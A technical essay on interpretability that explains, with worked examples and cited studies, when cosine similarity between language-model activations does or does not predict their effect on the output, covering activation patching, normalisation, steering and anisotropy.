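# When cosine similarity between model activations misleads about their effect on the output

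## Comparing two activations by angle and by effect

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers who study neural networks use it to compare activations, the vectors of numbers that a network holds at each layer while it processes an input. They often treat two activations as interchangeable when their cosine is near 1. Whether the activations are interchangeable depends on what the rest of the network computes from each of them, which the cosine doesn't measure, so the angle can be a good or a very bad guide to their effect on the output.

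### From an activation to a prediction

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and an activation (or hidden state) is its value for one token at one layer. Because each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, the activations just before and after a layer tend to have high cosine similarity.

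After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, write this step as

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,N(y)).$$

Here $y$ is the final activation and $N$ is a normalisation layer, which rescales a vector before the next computation. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised activation is that token's score, or logit. Softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which together form the output distribution.

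Only differences between logits matter here. As Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 1 to every logit leaves the output as it was. For two tokens A and B, with rows $w_A$ and $w_B$ in the unembedding and a normalised final activation $h$, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h .$$

So the odds of A versus B depend only on the component of $h$ along the difference of the two rows. The components orthogonal to that difference can change by any amount without affecting the odds.

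### Angle and distance

The cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$, and the Euclidean distance between them, are

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad \|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $\|a\|$ is the norm, or length, of $a$. Doubling $a$ changes the distance and leaves the cosine alone. If the two norms are $r$ and $R$ and the cosine is $c$, the squared distance is $r^2 + R^2 - 2rRc$, so norm and angle both enter it and can offset each other. Mudarisov and colleagues give a neat case. Hold $R$ fixed and let $r = 2cR$. As $c$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 the angle closes from 84° to 66°, and the distance stays at exactly $R$. They saw something of this kind in the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open language models, where activations turned towards their final direction while hardly getting any nearer to the final state.

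A high cosine also makes two activations seem closer than they are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, points out that a cosine of 0.95 still means an angle of 18°. If the two vectors have equal norm, the difference between them is nearly a third as long as either vector.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. Suppose the directions are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. By symmetry, we can treat one of them as the "north pole", as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts it, and the cosine is then one coordinate of the other. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$, and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For 768 dimensions, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach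 Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search models, gives a standard deviation of 0.036, with over 99.7% of random pairs within 0.108 of zero. At 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation falls to 0.016.

Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, though, so this baseline can be badly off for them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts was around 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.8 between two prompts is therefore typical in that Pythia model, although it would almost never occur between random directions.

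Cosine similarity caught on because it takes only one dot product and two norms, has fixed bounds, and doesn't require running the network again. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), for example, takes the cosine between the hidden states of successive layers, treats a very high value as a sign that the later layer contributes little new information, and classes a run of layers with similarities above 95% as "idle". Those layers may contribute little, but this is an inference from geometry to function that the cosine alone does not test.

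### Testing the effect directly

Activation patching compares the effects of two activations by putting one in the place of the other and letting the network finish its run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second run uses "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and one token position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved activation was enough to produce the behaviour in the new context. If the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

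The replacement can come from another prompt, or it can be a noisy copy, a reconstruction, or any other vector of the right size. This makes patching the natural test of functional similarity, which is how similar two activations are in what the rest of the network computes from them.

However, a patch that leaves the output unchanged shows only that the two activations are interchangeable in that run, with everything else in place. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one of them changes nothing because the other still produces the answer. Backup attention heads in real models behave similarly, taking over part of another head's job when an experimenter disables that head. The same two activations might not be interchangeable on other prompts or with the backup disabled. Unlike cosine similarity, functional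 similarity therefore depends on the context as well as the two activations.

One also has to choose how to measure the change in the output. The usual measure for the whole distribution is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and otherwise positive, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It generally changes if $p$ and $q$ trade places. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers who want a symmetric score commonly take the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint.

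Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL divergence for comparing full outputs, though it also picks up variation that an experimenter may not care about. For a narrow question, such as whether the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", they prefer the difference between the two logits. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. Patching tests an activation's effect on the output more directly than cosine similarity does, but its results still depend on these choices.

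### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has just two tokens, A and B, and the final activation has norm 100 after normalisation. Let the difference between the two unembedding rows, $w = w_A - w_B$, be a unit vector. Let $u$ be a unit vector perpendicular to both rows, so that moving along $u$ changes neither logit. Now take three activations.

$$h_1 = 100(\sin 0.04\; w + \cos 0.04\; u)$$
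$$h_2 = 100(-\sin 0.04\; w + \cos 0.04\; u)$$
$$h_3 = 100(\sin 0.04\; w - \cos 0.04\; u)$$

All three activations have norm 100 and lie almost entirely along $u$, in either the positive or negative direction. The log odds of A against B equal the activation's component along $w$. For $h_1$ this component is $100 \sin 0.04$, or about 4, so the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$. For $h_2$ it is about −4, so the probability of A is 0.02. The cosine of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is $\cos^2 0.04 - \sin^2 0.04 = \cos 0.08$, or 0.997, which corresponds to an angle of 4.6°. Patching $h_2$ into a run that had produced $h_1$ would change the output from A with probability 0.98 to B with probability 0.98.

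By contrast, $h_3$ points almost exactly opposite to $h_1$ but has the same component along $w$, so the two activations produce identical outputs.

| Pair | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Probability of A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0.997 | 8.0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 3.85 nats |
| $h_1$ and $h_3$ | −0.997 | 199.8 | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0 |

Euclidean distance takes norms into account but does no better than the cosine here. Both measures treat every direction in the space alike, while the unembedding changes the logits more for a step in some directions than for an equal step in others.

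The norm still matters a good deal. If we shrink all three vectors to norm 1 and keep the angles, the log odds become 0.04 and −0.04, and the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.49. The KL divergence between the outputs of $h_1$ and $h_2$ drops to 0.0008 nats, while the cosine between $h_1$ and $h_2$ stays at 0.997.

If two activations have the same known norm, the angle between them limits how much their effects on the output can differ. Two activations of norm $R$ at an angle $\theta$ are $2R\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, and the log odds between two tokens can differ by at most that distance times the norm of $w$. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ reaches this limit, with a difference of 8 in the log odds. The limit rules out little, since it allows an angle of 4.6° to reverse a near-certain prediction. The angle also sets no minimum difference, as $h_3$ shows.

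The example is contrived. In a real model, every direction may have some effect on the logits, and activations may not put nearly all of their length into a direction that has little effect. The arithmetic shows that cosine similarity can mislead, but only experiments can show how often it does. The example also uses the last vectors before the softmax, which are the easiest to analyze. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) confines its analysis to these vectors because existing theory covers them. In earlier layers, no fixed $w$ is available. The directions that affect the output depend on the later layers and on the activation itself, so finding them requires a local measure of sensitivity, such as a matrix that gives the approximate KL divergence for any small change.

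### Three questions under one word

Researchers who call two activations similar may mean any of three comparisons, and a given cosine does not mean the same thing in all three.

The two activations may come from different texts, such as the states at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Both states come from ordinary runs, and both reflect a lot that the prompts share, such as the English language, a landmark, and a statement about a location. The comparison tests whether states at a small angle also lead to similar predictions. A sensible baseline is the average cosine between activations from unrelated texts in the same model.

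Or they may be comparing an activation with a copy altered by adding noise, substituting a compressed reconstruction, or skipping a layer. The text is the same in both runs and the copy started out identical, so the cosine is often high, and that alone is not informative. The aim is to find out how much the alteration disturbs the computation, using the unaltered run as the baseline.

Unlike activations, directions for intervention need not be states of the network. An experimenter adds a steering vector to activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make its answers more polite. To compare two steering vectors by effect, we run the model once with each one added and check whether its behaviour changes in the same way. For these vectors, the chance value of $1/\sqrt{d}$ is a reasonable starting point for judging cosine similarity.

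A cosine of 0.5 between two steering vectors in 4,096 dimensions is 32 times the typical chance value, and most people would call the vectors related. The same cosine between the last states of two prompts in the Pythia model above would be lower than average. If an activation and its reconstruction have equal norm, a cosine of 0.5 means the error vector has the same norm as the activation.

### Comparing whole models

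All three comparisons take place inside one network. A larger literature covers comparisons between networks, and the survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives its standard vocabulary. Two models process the same $N$ inputs, and the activations at some layer of each model form a matrix with one row per input. A representational similarity measure compares these two matrices, while a functional similarity measure compares the two sets of outputs.

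Separately trained models need not order their neurons the same way, so most measures for comparing representations ignore permutations, and many also ignore rotations. Within a single model, the next layer's weights are fixed, so rotating an activation generally changes the output. Raw cosine similarity therefore at least has a clear purpose within one model, but using it between two models requires aligning their spaces first.

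According to the survey, one cannot generally expect the two kinds of measure to correlate. If two models differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with similar outputs may still have quite dissimilar representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes the same distinction for deep linear networks, where a change in one layer can cancel a change in the next.

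*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity, but it defines representational similarity as functional similarity on the task of reconstructing the input. Its result is therefore about the information one can recover from a representation, and doesn't imply that activations separated by a small angle produce similar outputs.

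The method most similar to patching in this literature is stitching, which feeds the early layers of one model into the later layers of another, often through a small trained connecting layer, and checks how well the hybrid performs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compares stitching with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a geometric score that ignores task performance. On BERT language models that did equally well on a familiar test but not on a harder one, both methods located the difference in the later layers. The methods gave different results on small transformers with different nonlinearities, SoLU and GeLU. Feeding SoLU layers into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse, but CKA cannot show this asymmetry because it gives the same score in both directions.

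## What placing activations on a sphere removes and keeps

The usual argument for using cosine similarity in language models is correct at the end of the network but incomplete earlier on. The argument is that only direction matters, because the model's normalisation layers rescale every activation to a standard norm, so two activations that point the same way give the same result afterwards.

Two kinds of normalisation layer are common. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced LayerNorm, and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which the Llama models use. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries,

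$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + b .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns the gain $g$ and the bias $b$, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Before the gain and bias, both formulas give a vector of norm almost exactly $\sqrt d$, which places it on a sphere. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that LayerNorm's gain and bias turn that sphere into an ellipsoid, which also changes the cosines between activations.

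### The last normalisation

Multiplying the final activation by a positive number $k$ scales both the numerator and denominator of the normalization by $k$, apart from $\varepsilon$, so the result stays the same. With a mean square of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ shortens the output by about five parts in a million, so it matters only for activations very close to zero. Only the unembedding and the softmax come after the normalization, so two final activations with a cosine of exactly 1 give the same output distribution whatever their norms. Their Euclidean distance could be large, so the angle is the better measure here.

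This guarantee covers a cosine of 1 and does not stretch to 0.99, as the reversed prediction in the two-token example showed.

### The same update turns a short state further

In most current language models the normalisation sits at the entrance to each layer, an arrangement called pre-norm:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(N(x_l)).$$

A layer takes two such steps, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part (MLP). Only the copy of $x_l$ that enters $f_l$ goes through $N$, so the $x_l$ in the sum keeps its full norm. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that two states with the same direction therefore get much the same update, but the update turns the shorter state further.

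For two parallel states, $10u$ and $100u$, the layer computes the same update, say $10v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors.

| | State of norm 10 | State of norm 100 |
|---|---|---|
| After the update | $10u + 10v$ | $100u + 10v$ |
| New norm | 14.1 | 100.5 |
| Angle turned | $\arctan(10/10) = 45°$ | $\arctan(10/100) = 5.7°$ |

The two states started with a cosine of 1 and are now 39.3° apart, with a cosine of 0.77. The next layer normalises again, but this time it receives two different directions, so it will generally compute two different updates. The difference also reaches later tokens through attention.

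Multiplying a state in the middle of the network by a very large $k$ shows how much the norm can affect the output. Because $f$ receives only normalised vectors, the later updates stay bounded and barely change the scaled state's direction. The output is then close to what one gets by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the intermediate state, a shortcut called the logit lens. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B and found that the KL divergence from the model's real prediction began to drop only around the middle of the network. A large enough $k$ in the first half should therefore replace the model's answer with a poor early prediction, even though the original and scaled states have a cosine similarity of 1.

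Norms vary a lot between layers in practice. The forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reported growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or a factor of about eight over the model's 48 layers. Addition alone should produce some growth. In the simplest case, described in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), $L$ layers contribute independent random vectors of norm 1. The expected squared norm of their sum is $L$, so a further layer needs an output of norm about $\sqrt L$ to have a comparable influence. Training can enlarge the later updates to keep up, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, works against this. Using ten maths problems, Csordás and colleagues found that the updates in Llama 3.1 70B became much smaller relative to the state around the middle of the network and grew again only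 in the last few layers.

For two states at the same layer, the more relevant quantity is the spread of norms within that layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured it three quarters of the way through seven models. These are four of them, with the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean:

| Model | Last token of prompt | All tokens of prompt | Generated tokens |
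|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |

The very large values for whole prompts in the Llama and Qwen models come mostly from the first token, whose norm can be far above the rest. The tenfold gap in the worked example is therefore realistic if one of the two states belongs to a first token, but not if the states belong to the last tokens of two prompts in Llama or Qwen. Those last-token norms typically differ by 8%, so an orthogonal update a tenth as long as the shorter state would turn that state by 5.7° and the longer one by 5.3°. I don't expect ignoring the norm to do much harm in that comparison, but it is riskier in Gemma.

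### LayerNorm also removes the mean

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling, but cosine similarity does not. Adding 10 to every entry of $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ gives $(13, 11, 9, 7)$. The two vectors have a dot product of 20 and norms of 4.47 and 20.49, so their cosine is 0.22, an angle of 77°. Subtracting their means, 0 and 10, makes them identical, so before gain and bias LayerNorm maps both to $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$. RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, gives the same output for the first vector but maps the second to $(1.27, 1.07, 0.88, 0.68)$.

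LayerNorm first removes the activation's component along the vector of ones, using the projection that *Dead Directions* (2026) writes as $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$. RMSNorm does not apply this projection. For a LayerNorm model, the natural cosine is therefore the one between centred activations, which equals the Pearson correlation of their entries.

Unlike the norm, the mean of an activation has no effect on the output at any depth in a model that applies LayerNorm before each layer and before the unembedding. If we add a constant $c$ to every entry of $x_l$, the layer computes the same update, so the sum $x_l + c\mathbf{1} + f_l(N(x_l))$ differs from the original only by $c\mathbf{1}$, which every later LayerNorm removes. Later LayerNorms don't remove the effect of multiplying $x_l$ by a constant, because this changes the proportions of $x_l$ and the update in the sum.

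Centring activations before taking their cosine may make little difference in trained models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that hidden states are on average already orthogonal to the vector of ones, even in models that use RMSNorm, which does not remove the component along that vector. Hidden states orthogonal to it have a mean of zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm normalise them in the same way. Centring is still worthwhile because individual hidden states may have a nonzero mean and it takes almost no compute.

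### Steering with the angle fixed

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested what the norm does when the direction stays the same. For each concept, such as positive sentiment or truthfulness, they took 256 pairs of contrasting texts and used the normalised difference between the mean activations as a unit vector $s$. They then split each hidden state into its norm $r$, its cosine with $s$, and a unit vector $v$ for the remaining direction, orthogonal to $s$. Their intervention replaces the state with

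$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;v\right).$$

The experimenter chooses the state's new cosine with the concept direction ($\gamma$) and the factor that multiplies its norm ($\beta$). Setting $\beta = 1$ gives spherical steering, which rotates the state without changing its norm.

Before any steering, linear classifiers were trained on the raw states, on the states rescaled to norm 1, and on the norms alone to find where the information about the concepts was. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%, respectively. Results were similar across the seven models and four datasets, with rescaling barely lowering accuracy and the norm alone doing little better than guessing. This is good evidence that direction carries these concepts, and people cite results like this in favour of cosine similarity.

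The steering results are less favourable. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of its value without steering. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column gives the range of average changes in the target behaviour across the four values of $\beta$.

| $\gamma$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=1.0$ | $\beta=1.1$ | $\beta=1.2$ | Range in target behaviour |
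|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.2 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 0.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 2.5 points |

Within a row, the steered versions of a given state differ only in norm, so their cosine with one another is 1. In the bottom row, their perplexities still differ by a factor of three, while the target behaviour changes by only 2.5 percentage points, so whether the norm matters depends on which effect one measures.

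The largest differences occur where steering has already made the model unusable, with perplexity at 83.5 times the normal value instead of 151.8 times. At $\gamma = 0.3$, where most of the gain in the target behaviour is already present, the norm hardly matters. The best $\beta$ for strong steering was the largest one tested, so the optimum may be higher. All of these results come from interventions at a single depth.

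Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much a state can represent, so that a strong concept crowds out everything else when the norm is fixed. The arithmetic partly supports this. With $\gamma = 0.7$ and the norm preserved, the part of the state orthogonal to $s$ has length $\sqrt{1-0.49}\,r = 0.71r$, and raising $\beta$ to 1.2 increases it to $0.86r$. But in a pre-norm model the next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same vector at every $\beta$. The norm can therefore only have an effect when later layers add their updates to the state, because an update turns a longer state less, as in the worked example.

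Turning the state toward $s$ at a fixed norm shrinks the part of the state orthogonal to $s$, whereas adding a multiple of $s$ leaves that part intact and lets the norm change. When Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods at the same final cosine with $s$ for each token, the additive method often kept perplexity much lower at high strengths. But when they added the same fixed vector to every token, rescaling the results to their original norms made little difference.

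### Models that keep their states on the sphere

*LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that limit the growth of the norm, including one that shrinks each layer's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{l+1}$ and one that normalises each layer's output. These designs reduce the imbalance between layers, but norms can still differ from token to token.

Figliolia and Millidge go further and make the turn independent of the norm. Their network multiplies each update by the current norm of the state, so $10u$ and $100u$ would turn by the same angle and stay parallel. This scaling alone was unstable because layer outputs tend to point along their inputs, which made the norm grow exponentially with depth. They fixed this by removing the part of each update parallel to the state. The network tracks the norm separately and uses it to set how sharp the output distribution is, so parallel states should favour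 the same tokens with different degrees of confidence.

nGPT, the normalised transformer that Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, introduced, gets rid of the norm altogether. Every hidden state has norm 1, and a layer moves it part of the way towards a suggested point before putting it back on the sphere:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \alpha \odot (h_A - h)\big).$$

Here $h_A$ is the output of the attention step, also rescaled to norm 1, and $\alpha$ is a learned vector of step sizes. The MLP step has the same form. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the attention step sizes averaged 0.20. If we treat $\alpha$ as a single number, an attention output orthogonal to the state turns the state by $\arctan(0.2/0.8) = 14°$ for every token. Because all states have the same norm, two states with a cosine of 1 are identical, and cosine and Euclidean distance rank all pairs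 the same way, so the objection from unequal norms no longer applies.

A small angle can still reverse a prediction. nGPT also rescales the rows of the unembedding to norm 1, so each raw logit is a cosine between −1 and 1. These logits are much too flat to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, even a logit of 1 for one token and −1 for all the others would give that token a probability of only 0.00015. The model therefore multiplies each logit by a learned scale. If that scale were 100 for both tokens in the two-token example, the calculation would be the same as before.

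Later work has mostly concerned training. Loshchilov and colleagues reported that nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than an ordinary transformer, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, found that the best learning rate for a small nGPT did not carry over to larger ones, and proposed a modified version for which it does. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, scaled the method to 30 billion parameters in a hybrid architecture and matched the ordinary model's loss with about half the training tokens. They changed the training recipe along with the normalisation and did not test every component separately, so placing activations on a sphere may not account for all of the saving.

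*Training nGPT* also reports that the average logit scale in an nGPT model with 8 billion parameters kept growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. If every logit scale doubles, the difference in log odds between two final states at a fixed angle doubles too. The same cosine similarity can therefore correspond to a larger difference in output late in training than early on.

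## Final states from different texts

Two final activations that point in exactly the same direction give the same prediction, but two different texts almost never produce such a pair. The practical concern is how far predictions diverge as the angle between the activations grows. Mudarisov and colleagues measured this most directly. They ran six open models, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3-8B, on 1,024 passages of 256 tokens each from FineWeb, a collection of web text. For each passage, they recorded the output distribution and the last token's activation after the last layer, just before the final normalisation. They then compared the cosine distance between pairs of these activations with the KL divergence between the two output distributions.

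The angle and the KL divergence rise together in all six models, but only loosely. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in KL divergence that a straight-line prediction from the angle accounts for, which is about 6% in Mistral and 40% in Qwen.

The scoring method may explain some of that shortfall. KL divergence has no upper bound while cosine distance stops at 2, so the true relationship could be strong but nonlinear, and a Pearson correlation would understate it. Swapping the two texts also changes the KL divergence but not the cosine, and the cosine doesn't account for the gain of the final normalisation. Mudarisov and colleagues have not released their code or activations, so outsiders can't yet work out how much each of these differences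 contributes.

Passages picked from the web also tend to produce quite different final predictions. The correlation therefore probably reflects pairs that are far apart, and it gives little evidence about whether a cosine of 0.99 can safely be treated as a match.

### What the angle gets right

Cosine does better on group averages. When Mudarisov and colleagues grouped the final states by their most probable next token, states within a group lay closer together on average than states from different groups. This held in all six models, for both cosine and Euclidean distance.

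Their other test covers tokens ranked below the model's first choice. Suppose the model's first choice after some passage is "Paris" and its second is "Lyon". For the second rank, they collected the other passages after which "Lyon" was the first choice, and averaged the distances between those passages' final states and the original passage's. They repeated this for lower ranks. The cosine distance tended to be larger at lower ranks in all six models, so the angle reflects something about the lower-ranked tokens as well as the first choice. Under Euclidean distance the trend was significant in four of the six models, but not in Gemma-2B (p = 0.63) or Qwen2.5-1.5B (p = 0.11). One likely reason is that Euclidean distance includes differences in norm, which the final normalisation discards.

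A passage counts toward the average at a given rank only if its token at that rank is the first choice of some other passage in the sample, so the averages at different ranks cover different sets of passages. Individual pairs can also vary widely around these averages, which is how Mistral-7B can show the trend with a correlation of only 0.25.

### Turning towards the final state without getting closer

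The same study measured how far each passage's activation was from its own final state at each layer. An activation can turn towards its final state without getting nearer if its norm grows at the same time. Suppose the final state has norm 100 and the activation has norm 20, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. The distance between them is 100. If the activation only turns, to a cosine of 0.4, the distance falls to 94. If it only grows, to a norm of 80, the distance rises to 122. If it does both, the distance stays at 100. A higher cosine reduces the squared distance in proportion to the activation's norm, so turning makes little difference while that norm is small. Growth in norm increases the distance whenever the activation's norm, as a fraction of the final state's, is larger than the cosine. Since norms usually grow with depth, a flat curve of Euclidean distance is poor evidence that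 the middle layers are doing nothing.

Mudarisov and colleagues also counted how many of the other 1,023 final states were closer to an activation than the final state from the same passage. From the first layer on, the passage's own final state was closer than the average alternative in all six models. But under Euclidean distance, hundreds of alternatives were closer in five of the models through much of their depth. The count often fell earlier under cosine distance.

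In high dimensions, the number of closer alternatives can fall very fast as the cosine rises. If the alternatives pointed in isotropic random directions in $D$ dimensions, the share of them with a cosine above $a$ would be about $1 - \Phi(\sqrt{D}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,023 alternatives, an activation with a cosine of 0.01 to its own final state would have about 267 closer alternatives. At 0.03 there would be about 28, and at 0.05 fewer than one. Raising the cosine from 0.01 to 0.05, which is 2% of the scale from −1 to 1, would therefore move the right final state from around 268th place to first.

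Real final states are not isotropic, and how much this matters varies a lot between models. In Gemma-7B, estimates of the share of closer alternatives were typically off by a factor of about 80 when they assumed an isotropic distribution. The error fell to a factor of 1.3 with a distribution that had several preferred directions and was fitted to final states from other documents. In Llama-3-8B, the two distributions gave nearly equally accurate estimates.

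Shared surface features can also make states close in angle. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the final states from passages ending in the same token were closer in angle than the passage's own final state, compared with 6% for passages ending in different tokens.

### Why unrelated texts have high cosines

Cosines between activations from unrelated texts can be much higher than the averages of 0.2 and 0.8 given earlier. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states from models processing ten languages. At the layers where the languages overlapped most, it was between 0.86 and 0.99, with Qwen3-8B at the top of that range. Anisotropy is the term for this crowding of activations into a narrow range of directions.

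A shared mean is one cause. Write each activation as $m + e_i$, where $m$ is the average over many texts and $e_i$ is the part specific to text $i$. Every dot product then contains $\|m\|^2$. If $m$ is three times as long as the specific parts, two texts whose specific parts are orthogonal to each other and to $m$ have a cosine of 9/10. (This $m$ is a vector, and is not the mean of one activation's own entries that LayerNorm subtracts.)

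The shared part affects the output, for instance by raising the logits of common words after every text, but it doesn't change how the log odds between two tokens differ from one text to another. For normalised final activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, the log odds of token A against token B differ between the texts by $(w_A - w_B)\cdot(h_1 - h_2)$. Anything common to both activations cancels in $h_1 - h_2$, but it still contributes to their cosine similarity.

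A constant shared part $m$ inflates cosines without changing their order if all activations have norm $R$ and their specific parts $e_i$ are orthogonal to $m$. The cosine of two activations is then $(\|m\|^2 + e_1\cdot e_2)/R^2$, so removing $m$ shifts and rescales every cosine by the same amounts. Any Pearson correlation with the cosines also stays the same. The low correlation in Mistral-7B therefore can't come from a constant shared mean alone.

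Holmström and colleagues found something similar in real models. One measure they tested scores how far a model mixes its languages, from 0 to 1, using each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. Subtracting the mean changed this score by 0.003 on average. Across 21 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well training on English carried over to other languages. So the order of cosines can be informative even where random pairs average 0.99. However, this correlation is across whole models from only five families, and does not concern the outputs of individual pairs of texts.

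### A few very large coordinates

A few coordinates can distort cosine similarity more than a constant mean does. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate, $a_i b_i / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They did this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four older language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed over 99% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.89, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. They called such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

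A large coordinate that never varied would only raise every cosine. Deleting the top coordinates and correlating the new cosines with the old ones tests whether the rogue dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones after just one of the 768 coordinates was deleted. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 23% after three coordinates were deleted. The same deletion in GPT-2's embedding layer, before any context enters, produced cosines that explained 99.6%.

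They then set single coordinates to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original output. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly affected the output distribution. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where zeroing one of these "rogue dimensions" often changed the output more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate. They zeroed each coordinate through the gain and bias of a normalisation layer, so it still counted towards the norm by which that layer divides all the others. The test therefore measures the effect of removing a coordinate's value from later computations, but not the coordinate's effect on the scale of the others.

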